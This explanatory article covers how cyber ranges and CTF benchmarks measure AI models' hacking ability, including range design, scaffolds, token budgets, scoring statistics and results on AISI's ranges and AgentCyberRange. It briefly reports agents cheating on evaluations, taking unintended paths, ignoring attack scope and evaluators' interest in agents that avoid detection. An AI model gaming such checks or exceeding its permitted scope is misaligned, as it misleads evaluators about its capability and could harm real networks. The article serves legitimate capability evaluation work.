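# Cyber Ranges as Tests of AI Hacking Ability: Design, Configuration Errors and Unintended Solutions

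## What is a cyber range, and why are AI models tested in one?

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines where people or programs can practise attacks and observers can measure how well they do. AI laboratories and government institutes now test AI models by telling them to break into these networks and recording how far they get. The testers want to find out how dangerous a model could be in an attacker's hands, preferably before the public can use it.

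The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). By December 2026 two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened range in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That range had no deliberately planted weaknesses.

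Many range tests take their goal from a smaller exercise, the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. The organisers hide a secret string, the flag, on a protected system, and a player wins by retrieving it. Ghanem (2025) points out in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that this makes grading very easy, because a program only has to check whether two strings match.

### One attempt, from prompt to flag

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. Cybench is a public set of 40 CTF challenges for language models. In one of them, a website asks visitors for a password and a one-time code. The prompt gives the model the site's address, the goal of capturing the flag, and a list of files, including a copy of the site's source code. The copy contains a dummy flag, and the real flag is only on the server.

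A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators connect it to an agent scaffold, software that lets it run commands. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. The model reads the prompt and writes a response containing notes on its progress and one command. The scaffold runs the command on a Linux machine with security tools installed and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next response. In this challenge, the files contain a username and password, and a programming error lets a visitor bypass the one-time code. An agent that finds both can log in, read the flag and submit it. A checking program compares the submission with the answer key and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

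A score reflects both the model and its scaffold. Cybench's scaffold showed the model only the original prompt and the last three exchanges, so the model lost earlier findings unless it had copied them into its notes. When Zhang and colleagues tried a more flexible terminal and web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the standard scaffold, and GPT-4o did worse.

Testers also have to limit how long an attempt can run. Cybench capped the number of exchanges, while AISI sets a token budget, the maximum amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of one). AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on its easier CTF challenges, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on its ranges. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was still making progress as it neared the highest limit. The size of the budget can decide the outcome. In the December 2026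 test that Help Net Security covered, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, so a budget of 2.5 million tokens would have stopped it about 3% of the way through.

The transcript is the record of everything the agent wrote, ran and saw in one attempt. It matters because the checking program checks only the string the agent submits. Zhang and colleagues report a run in which GPT-4o worked through the website challenge with guiding questions. It failed to say which file contained the error, but the next question named the file, and the model then submitted the right flag. Only the transcript can show whether an agent took the route the designers planned (the intended solution) or another one (an unintended solution).

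### From contests for people to test sets for models

CTF challenges and ranges were both used by people before they were used to test AI models. Teams compete in CTF contests for points and prizes, and teachers use the challenges to train and measure security skills. Ghanem thinks training people is probably still the biggest market for ranges, which can, for instance, show defenders what an attack looks like to the attacker.

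AI agents have since entered the contests. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reported in June 2025 on two that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had organised. In the smaller one, against roughly 150 human teams, four AI agents solved 19 of 20 puzzles. The larger one had nearly 18,000 human players, and the best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges. Many of the 62 required interaction with an external machine, but most of the agents had been designed to work on a single local computer, so the lower score partly reflects their scaffolds.

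CTF challenges appealed to evaluators because they were fast to use. Ghanem explains that AISI often has only a short time with an unreleased model, and that in 2023 it chose CTF challenges, which a program could grade, over the question-and-answer tests that were usual then. Hundreds of people have already tried the public challenges, which provides a human baseline. However, players also publish their solutions, which may be in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose challenges from recent contests, nearly half of them newer than the training data of all but one of the models they tested. The fastest human teams had needed between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours for these challenges. In 2024, no model working without hints solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

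Anthropic began its own cybersecurity tests with Cybench in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later added CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks based on flaws in real software. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 projects. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the unpatched code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. *ExploitBench* (2026) measures how far an agent gets in turning a flaw into a working attack.

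Neither CyberGym nor ExploitBench settles how dangerous a model is. CyberGym counts a success when an input crashes the old version of a program but not the repaired one. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) argues that this difference does not identify which defect caused the crash. An agent can therefore get credit for a real flaw other than the one described. ExploitBench no longer separates the best models from each other. SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in the company's own testing.

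### Why evaluators moved on to whole networks

Each of these tasks tests one skill, usually on one machine. An intruder in a company's network has to complete many such tasks in sequence. The following invented network, which serves as an example from here on, takes five steps to attack. Its designers have hidden the flag in the research database.

| Step | Target | Weakness the designers planted | What the agent gains |
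|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outer web server | Out-of-date software | Control of the only machine an outsider can reach, and a stored login |
| 2 | Staff laptop | Accepts the stored login | An employee's access to the file server |
| 3 | File server | One document, among thousands, contains a password | The administrator's password |
| 4 | Administrator account | The password still works | Permission to open every machine |
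| 5 | Research database | Trusts the administrator completely | The flag |

The sequence of weaknesses is the planted attack path. Each step alone would make an ordinary CTF challenge, but connecting the steps is difficult. On the file server, nobody tells the agent that it needs a password or that one exists, and it may spend hours on documents that lead nowhere. Real ranges can be much longer. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts.

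The prompt need not be much longer than for a single challenge. OpenAI reports that for one AISI range, agents had to act as security experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt also set out the scope, meaning the systems the agent was permitted to attack, and named several that were off limits. Some tests start with the attacker already inside the network, which is called an assumed compromise. As Ghanem described them in early 2025, AISI's ranges started this way because there are many ways to get in and the interesting part comes afterwards. In the example network, such a test would start on the staff laptop.

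Ghanem argues for ranges because he sees three problems with CTF challenges. First, he finds them unrealistic. They mostly run on Linux servers, while an attacker on a corporate network also has to deal with Windows. They also end once the player has found a string, while a range can test whether the agent got the data out or changed the behaviour of an industrial controller. Second, he finds them too simple. A typical challenge has a handful of containers (small, isolated software environments) on a flat network where each can connect to all the others, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Much of a real intrusion is patient searching, which Ghanem calls "incredibly boring" and therefore unsuitable for contest players, but he suspects that the important bottlenecks are there. Third, CTF challenges rarely include good defensive monitoring, and he would probably want to check first whether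 an agent can avoid getting caught.

He concedes that one could add each of these to a CTF challenge, but AISI decided that with so many additions it might as well build from scratch. It had also found existing ranges unsuitable. Ranges made for human training tend to demonstrate a single weakness and give the player few ways to go wrong.

Results from Irregular, a security company that tests models for the laboratories, suggest that in early 2026 the difference between performance on narrow tasks and on long scenarios was large enough to justify the effort of testing models in a range. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that in Irregular's tests the model's average success rate was 88% on narrow network-attack tasks and 11% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long scenarios with many steps. By September the gap had shrunk. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the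 newer model solved 20 of 22 narrow tasks at least once and averaged 59% on the scenarios, although solving a task at least once is a more generous measure than an average success rate.

Scenarios also require planning. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for rating a scenario's difficulty, usually from 0 to 10. Planning and coordination across the whole operation can contribute up to two points on top of the technical steps. Irregular, which sells the kind of test that the system rates, calls that weight its current best estimate.

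Ranges, however, have been slow to add monitoring. AISI wrote in April 2026 that its ranges still lacked active defenders and did not penalize agents for setting off alarms. The hardened range of December had automated protection on its machines, but no human or AI responded to intrusions. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limitation in its own range, and adds that the simulated networks contain less clutter than networks in real use, which makes the best route easier to spot.

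### Who runs the tests, and why the safeguards are off

OpenAI uses its range to help rate the risk of its models. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe harms, rates a model's cyber capability as High if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI considers good results on its range, on professional CTF challenges and on a benchmark of web vulnerabilities necessary but not sufficient for that rating. It still treated GPT-5.4 as High, and applied the matching safeguards, because after those results it could no longer rule out the capability. A poor result can therefore help to clear a model, while a good one leads to precautions even when doubts remain about what it proves. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, which it rated one level higher,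 at Critical, needed additional safeguards before release.

Anthropic likewise uses its tests to design safeguards and prepare releases. It brings in outside partners such as Irregular because they offer an independent view and more varied environments than it could build alone.

Governments also test models. AISI gets access to models before launch, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes, and its results inform policy and advice to defenders. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI lists a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It also lists joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute.

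Evaluators often run these tests without the misuse filters that accompany the public version of a model. With the filters on, a blocked attempt would count as a failure, and the score would reflect the filter as much as the model. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, says the aim is to assess the maximum capability of models, and stresses that the public does not get them in this form.

Switching off the filters leaves some restraints in place. In the tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models ran without filters or the usual monitoring, but they still had their safety training, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes uses. Anthropic says that testing models this way is safe only if the test environment properly contains them.

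## How is a range for AI agents designed and built?

The design of a range starts with a threat model, which describes what kind of organisation the assumed attacker targets, what they want there and what they can already do. AISI commissioned its own CTF challenges before adapting any public ones because, as Ghanem explains, it believed it understood the risks it wanted to model better than the contest organisers did.

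Evaluators learn nothing about attacks that the threat model leaves out. AgentCyberRange, a public set of ranges and web applications that researchers at Fudan University released in June 2026, has no phishing, no attacks through cloud accounts and no attacks on Windows domains (which many companies use to manage their computers and user accounts). Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) acknowledge these gaps in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. When Ghanem spoke in February 2025, AISI did not test whether an agent could trick an employee inside the network. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, complain that existing benchmarks also missed some critical steps, such as chaining attacks together and controlling captured machines remotely.

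### Laying out the network

Designers divide the network into segments separated by firewalls, so that an agent has to take over one machine before it can reach the next. In the example network, the outer web server can reach the staff laptop, but only the laptop can reach the file server. If the firewall rules mistakenly allow too much, the web server might reach the research database directly, and an agent could skip the steps that the designers wanted to measure. If the rules block too much, the laptop can't reach the file server, and every model fails at step 3, however good it is.

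A realistic network also contains machines that are not on any attack path. AgentCyberRange has eight ranges, each with 15 to 23 machines spread over three to seven networks. Together they have 156 internal machines, of which 43 belong to an attack path and 113 are decoys. An agent that tests everything it finds will therefore spend most of its time on decoys.

The technology used to build a range limits what its network can contain. Liu and colleagues build their ranges from containers and connect them through isolated virtual networks. The range exercises in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), a collection of security tests, also run in containers. Ghanem rejected containers for AISI because they make it hard to run anything except Linux or to install realistic monitoring. AISI instead used virtual machines, which are complete simulated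 computers with their own operating systems, and ran them on powerful physical servers. This let it run Windows and configure the network almost as it liked.

Virtual machines have drawbacks too. AISI's hardest range is Zero Energy, the hardened range that two OpenAI models solved in the December results. Help Net Security reports that AISI turned off a group of Windows security features there because they did not work well on virtual machines nested inside other virtual machines. The models therefore faced weaker protection than a well-run company could have had, for a reason unrelated to the threat model.

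### Planting the weaknesses

In most ranges, the designers then plant weaknesses along the route. AgentCyberRange, for example, has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were previously undisclosed, and the designers created the other 36. The public ones are realistic, but a model may remember a published attack. The designers created new ones by removing safety checks. In one case, they removed a check from a file-reading function deep inside an application. An agent has to find that function before it can attack it. The designers excluded flaws that nobody could find from outside, such as one that requires names found only in the source code.

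The weaknesses have to fit together, which is harder than planting them one by one. Ghanem gives the example of a suspicious-looking document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network is set up. Some programs generate ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses, but he thinks coherent clues like this are hard to produce that way. The password document in the example network is such a clue, and it is useful only if it contains the administrator's real password. If someone changes that password during setup, the planted attack path breaks at step 4, although every machine still appears to work. Designers can guard against this by replaying a reference solution, a known working attack, to confirm that the range can be solved.

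A reference solution can't show that the planted path is the only one. Real software contains flaws the range's designers don't know about, and agents found some of them in AgentCyberRange. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found that a flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating content with AI, let an attacker write files outside the intended folder.

### What the agent starts with

The agent's starting position determines which parts of an attack the test can measure. The Last Ones starts from an assumed compromise, so it doesn't test the break-in. In AgentCyberRange, the agent is given the address of an entry machine and has to take over that machine before it can go further.

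The actual starting position can also differ from the planned one. On Zero Energy, a router error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test two starting positions in the next version, one outside the network and one inside.

The agent works from its own machine. On both Zero Energy and AgentCyberRange, this machine resembles a penetration tester's computer and runs Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools, or something similar. Liu and colleagues added further tools from their own experience and wrote short instructions for them. Without these, an agent might fail because a tool was missing or unfamiliar, and its low score would be mistaken for a lack of skill. Even so, most of the agents attacking the web applications relied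 mainly on two general-purpose programs. Only GPT-5.5 visibly used a specialised tool for finding hidden pages.

Results also depend on how well the scaffold suits the model. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that a good match could change results by a factor of up to 2.6 in contests where agents attack and defend at the same time. Liu and colleagues ran each model in its own company's scaffold where one existed, but ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code. A low score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro may therefore partly reflect a scaffold designed for a different model.

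Instructions can range from a bare objective to something close to a plan. On Zero Energy, the models received the objective and nothing else. AgentCyberRange has three levels of help. Applied to the example network, they would look like this:

| Level | What the agent would know about the example network |
|---|---|
| 0 | The address of the outer web server |
| 1 | Also a map showing the laptop, the file server and the research database |
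| 2 | Also that the web server's software is out of date and that a document on the file server contains a password |

Running the same range at several levels helps show where an agent struggles. An agent that succeeds with the map and fails without it probably has trouble exploring. If it fails even at level 2, it can't carry out an attack that has largely been described to it.

The instructions also define the scope, and an error in the scope can penalize the better-behaved agent. Suppose the prompt for the example network leaves the file server off the list of permitted targets. An agent that respects the scope can't get past step 2, while one that ignores it can go on to collect the flag.

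### Stopping, checking and starting again

Evaluators can limit an attempt by tokens, actions or time. AISI sets a token budget and has found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of models and how fast the best ones seem to be improving. Liu and colleagues allowed 150 steps for a web application and 500 for a range, with a two-hour limit for either. An agent could also stop early if it believed it had finished.

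A time limit can penalize a model for responding slowly. GLM-5.1 took 111 minutes on average on AgentCyberRange's ranges, so the two-hour limit probably ended many of its attempts. Two hours is also short for this kind of work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for its range The Last Ones, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours. AgentCyberRange scores therefore measure what the systems can do in two hours, and they could well be higher with more time.

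A flag makes success easy to check, but an agent that fails at the last step scores the same zero as one that fails at once. Ghanem describes two remedies: dividing the task into checkpoints, or having a program review the transcript and summarise where the agent got stuck. Instead of a flag, AgentCyberRange uses a program that checks markers on each machine. Some tasks require a marker in an area reserved for the administrator, which distinguishes full control of a machine from an ordinary user's access.

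For the web applications, the program first checks whether the attack had a real effect, for example whether the agent could read a random string from the database. It then compares the address the agent attacked with the one in the reference solution. CyberGym can give credit for the wrong flaw, and this comparison avoids that. But a valid attack may get no credit if the designers didn't think of it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they check additional flaws by hand and keep them out of the main score.

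Checks can also wrongly pass an agent. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a passed check alone does not show that the agent did the intended work.

Finally, evaluators have to restore the range between attempts. An agent might change the administrator's password in the example network, which would block the next agent at step 4. It might also leave a copy of the flag on the staff laptop, where the next agent would find it at step 2. Either way, the second result would depend on the first, so evaluators would learn less from repeating the test than they expected.

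CAGE, the software that runs AgentCyberRange, deals with this by giving each attempt its own copy of the targets. It checks that the machines are ready and cleans up afterwards. It also records why the attempt ended, for instance because the agent ran out of steps or couldn't log in to the model's service. Without this record, a technical breakdown could count as the model's failure. One of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, and AISI calculated the model's success rate from the runs that finished.

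### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or sections. Its 32 steps run from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. They follow what Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* calls an enterprise kill chain, meaning the usual stages of an attack on a company. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them, an average of just under 40 minutes per step.

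AISI plots the number of steps a model completes against the tokens it has used. It also marks important milestones, so an incomplete attempt still yields information. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the curve can't show why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for the next step, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going. To find out, evaluators could start a fresh attempt at the step where it got stuck. If the model then succeeds, the length of the attack was probably the problem.

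Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, a computer system that operates physical equipment. It has only seven steps, according to the blog monkfrom.earth, but having fewer steps does not necessarily make it easier. In the tests that AISI published in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in none.

The model had got stuck in the ordinary IT systems in Cooling Tower, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Ranges with a single path generally have this weakness, because a difficult early step can prevent evaluators from testing the skill for which they built the range. In *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, Tech Jack Solutions reported that the model had completed Cooling Tower in about three of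 ten attempts by mid-May, a figure the publisher had not yet checked against AISI's own account.

AISI had help from a contractor, the American security company SpecterOps. The company's data sheet, *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026), quotes AISI's thanks for its expertise in "designing and building" the ranges used in AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. SpecterOps also helped build Zero Energy, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review that range's security architecture.

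Ghanem thinks good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which may be why an institute would need such help. SpecterOps, which tests clients' networks by breaking into them, says that its scenarios use attacks that worked there, and that each scenario has defined boundaries and at least one known way to complete it. These are a vendor's claims, but attacks that succeeded against real companies seem a sensible basis for a realistic range. However, human experts chose those attacks, and a more persistent AI agent might use others.

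The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms in these tests, so a reckless agent could do as well as a careful one. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks where the attacker already has access.

Several of AgentCyberRange's ranges run antivirus software, and some contain honeypots, which are fake targets that alert the defenders when someone interacts with them. In selected ranges, an AI agent acts as the defender and reacts to repeated failed logins or conspicuous scanning. Some machines also restart from time to time, so an attacker loses access unless it has prepared a way back in.

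The agents coped with part of this. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, they could alter the file and quickly regain access. But they set off honeypots repeatedly and left warnings in the logs. This carelessness would have had no consequences on a range without defenders.

### How six systems did on AgentCyberRange

Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, each three times. The table shows the results at level 0, where the agents received no hints. "Average" is the mean success rate over the three attempts. Under "Any attempt", a task counts as solved if the combination completed it at least once.

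| System | Web applications: average | Web applications: any attempt | Ranges: average | Ranges: any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16% | 28% | 32% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 15% | 26% | 15% | 22% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12% | 21% | 13% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8% | 15% | 11% | 20% |
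| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 3% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

GPT-5.5 leads by a little on the web applications and by a lot on the ranges, where its average is about twice that of the next system. The comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 is less certain than it looks, because Opus refused to continue in 12 attempts on the ranges for safety reasons. Liu and colleagues excluded these attempts, so its score is based on fewer of them.

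The gap between the two columns for each part shows how much luck is involved. In one range, GPT-5.5 tried a standard attack tool on a machine and failed to break in, but in another attempt at the same range it wrote its own attack and succeeded. The ranges also differed greatly in difficulty. The best systems took over nearly everything in some ranges and never got past the entry point in others.

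Most failures on the web applications came from poor exploration. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Telling the systems which pages were vulnerable raised the success rate by as much as 22 percentage points.

On the ranges, a map of the network gave little help to several systems, which still had to work out how to get from one machine to another. More concrete hints about the weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's average from 32% to 46%, so it still failed more than half of the tasks when it largely knew where to look.

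In one case Liu and colleagues describe, the agents had to take over a company's internal wiki, search it for login details, use these to reach a source code store, and find a flaw there that opened the next machine. They broke into the wiki but did not search it systematically, so they missed the rest of the path. In the example network, the same failure would be an agent reaching the file server but never finding the document with the password. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing, did no better on the cases that had defeated the others. The agents also wasted many steps on machines with no weaknesses.

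Liu and colleagues conclude that the systems cannot yet reliably carry out an attack from beginning to end. That was reasonable in June 2026, given their results and the two-hour limit, but it may no longer hold for the best models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra repeatedly solved Zero Energy, which also has several connected networks, although they started from an easier position than AISI had planned and had far more time.

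CAIBench covers more kinds of tests but is less useful on ranges. It has over 10,000 tasks and questions in five categories. Its range exercises are also meant for practising network defence and responding to attacks. The main results come from the other categories, where models had about 70% success on security questions, 20–40% in contests that combine attack and defence, and 22% on robotics tasks. These results support using practical tests of some kind, because models that knew the right answers often couldn't act on them.

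### Open and private ranges

Anyone can download AgentCyberRange, including the CAGE software and the complete dataset. Other researchers can therefore repeat the tests, look for configuration errors and try newer models under the same conditions. But its contents may also end up in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, like published solutions to CTF challenges.

The previously undisclosed flaws in AgentCyberRange offer some protection against models recalling solutions from training, but this is unlikely to last. Liu and colleagues reported the flaws to the software's developers before adding them to the dataset, and in some cases waited for a repair. No instructions for exploiting the repaired flaws were public at the time of publication. A later model may have been trained on the dataset or on other people's accounts of solving it, so a high score could partly reflect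 memory.

The Last Ones is private, which makes it better suited to comparisons over time. AISI has used it to test models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, and the comparison would mean little if the later models had been trained on details of the range. But keeping the range private also means that outsiders have to rely on AISI's description. They can't replay an attack or inspect the firewall rules, and they know about the router error in Zero Energy only because AISI disclosed it.

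Commercial ranges fall between public and private ones. SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made scenarios, and its intended customers include AI companies and governments. In principle, a laboratory and a government institute could use the same scenario and compare their results without publishing it. But if the laboratory had already used the scenario to improve its model, the institute's test would no longer be fair.

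Openness probably affects the design too. Containers suit a range that will be released publicly because they are easy to copy and run on ordinary computers. AISI's virtual machines on large servers allow more realistic networks but are harder to share. To get one result that others can check and another that is protected from leaked answers, an evaluator can run a model on an open range and a private range of similar difficulty. If the model does much better on the open range, it may have seen the answers.

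## How are attempts scored, and how certain are the scores?

After an attempt, evaluators have to turn a transcript of up to 100 million tokens into a number. They can report how often a model completes the whole range, how many steps it completes on average, how far its best attempt got, what it achieved within a fixed token budget, or how long a human expert would have needed for the same work. The choice of measure can change which of two models scores better.

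The same thing happens in hacking contests. In November 2025 Hack The Box, a security training company, gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and teams using AI. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026), the teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, and the best of them worked three to four times faster. But the only team to solve all 36 challenges was a human-only team. The best team with AI solved 32.

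### Completions and average steps

Suppose two invented models each attack the example network five times:

| | Steps completed in each attempt | Full completions | Average steps | Best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2 of 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Model B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 of 5 | 4.0 | 4 |

Model A usually fails at the staff laptop, but it gets the flag whenever it gets past that step. Model B always becomes administrator but never opens the research database. Model A therefore has more completions, while Model B completes more steps on average. An attacker who can try again would prefer Model A, at least on a network where nobody reacts to failed attempts, but one who could do the last step by hand would prefer Model B.

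The difference between real models is usually smaller. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both averaged around 22 steps on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two. If a completed attempt counts as 32 steps, GPT-5.5 got slightly further in its unfinished attempts, averaging between 19 and 20 steps compared with about 18 for Mythos Preview.

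Small improvements at each step can raise the completion rate a lot, because one failed step can end the whole attack. Suppose every step had the same, independent chance of success. A model would have to succeed at 96.3% of the steps it tried to complete a 32-step range in 30% of attempts, and at 98.4% to complete it in 60%. It could therefore double its completions by making roughly two fewer mistakes per hundred steps.

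TechInformed notes that the later steps of The Last Ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Going from step 25 to step 30 is therefore probably harder than going from step 5 to step 10, although both add five steps to the score.

An average also depends on how the evaluators credit skipped steps. Suppose a firewall error lets an agent skip steps 2 to 4 of the example network. If the evaluators count only the steps the agent performed, it scores 2 out of 5, which is low for a successful theft. If they credit every step up to the furthest one it reached, it scores 5 out of 5, which includes credit for skills it never used.

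Published descriptions of The Last Ones use both wordings. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the score as the proportion of the 32 steps completed. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gives the step that each model "reached" on average. Neither wording makes clear whether an agent gets credit for a step it bypassed. This probably makes little difference to most results, because the steps are largely sequential and an agent can't easily skip them. It would matter most in an attempt where a configuration error let the agent skip steps.

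### Results on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The longest comparison comes from AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range.

The table shows results with 100 million tokens. Its last column gives a 95% interval, the range of true completion rates reasonably compatible with the result. A dash marks an average that AISI showed only as a curve.

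| Published in 2026 | Model | Full completions | Average steps | 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0–28% |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 | 11–60% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | about 22 | 6–51% |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | 31–83% |
| May | GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | – | 11–60% |
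| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 2–40% |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, confirms Tech Jack Solutions' figure of three completions in ten attempts for Cooling Tower. These were the first completions by any model, and they came from the later checkpoint (a version saved during development) of Mythos Preview. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 had failed to complete the range in its first tests.

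UK AISI / CAISI reported that four closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) had completed The Last Ones by July. The best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on AISI's July chart, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

Kimi K3 was far behind them, and it leads Opus 4.6 on completions and average steps only because of one successful attempt. Its nine unfinished attempts averaged about 15 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

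### What ten attempts can show

With only ten attempts, a model's score depends heavily on chance. A model that completed the range 45% of the time in the long run would score three or fewer out of ten in about 27% of tests, and six or more in about 26%. The results of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could both have come from a model with that success rate.

The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty. Call the observed completion rate *r*, the number of attempts *n*, and the unknown true rate *p*. The interval contains every value of *p* for which

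|*r* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much observed rates typically vary around the true rate. The factor 1.96 makes the interval a 95% interval. For three completions in ten attempts, *r* is 0.30. If the true rate were 60%, the standard error would be about 0.155, and 1.96 times that is 0.304. The observed rate is 0.30 below 60%, which is just within that distance, so the interval includes 60%. A true rate of 11% is just within range on the low side, and solving for both ends gives an interval of 11% to 60%.

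A simpler textbook formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate instead of the true one. When a model succeeds every time, this formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, completed AISI's hardened range Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, but the Wilson interval for its true success rate extends down to 12 / (12 + 1.96²), or about 76%. Mathur reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted attempts, which puts the lower end of its interval at about 74%. These results show that both models are reliable on this range, but not which is more reliable.

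The intervals cover only chance variation between repeated attempts at the same test. The router error on Zero Energy gave the models the same unintended advantage in every attempt, so running 1,200 attempts instead of 12 still wouldn't show how they would have done without it.

To compare two models, we can calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if their true completion rates were equal. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and the earlier checkpoint in three of ten. Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small samples, gives a probability of about 37% for this comparison, so the result is weak evidence that the later checkpoint is better on that range. The improvement is more believable because the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had failed.

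The figure is about 6% for six completions against Kimi K3's one, just above the usual 5% threshold, and about 2% for seven against one. Samples of this size can distinguish the strongest models from those that rarely succeed, but they can't rank models with one, two or three completions. Chance alone could explain GPT-5.5's move from two completions to three.

Evaluators would need roughly 40 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. AISI can probably afford that many. It put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 40 attempts with Opus would cost about $3,400. The short time that AISI gets with unreleased models may be a bigger obstacle than cost.

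AISI's charts of The Last Ones show the best attempt for some models. This is useful because an attacker may need only one success, but the best result tends to improve with more attempts. A model with a true completion rate of 10% has a 41% chance of at least one completion in five attempts, 65% in ten and 88% in twenty. One model's best attempt can therefore be better than another's simply because it had more attempts.

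The charts also shade the area between each model's worst and best attempts. Readers could easily mistake this area for the uncertainty of the average, but it tends to widen with more attempts, even as the average becomes more certain.

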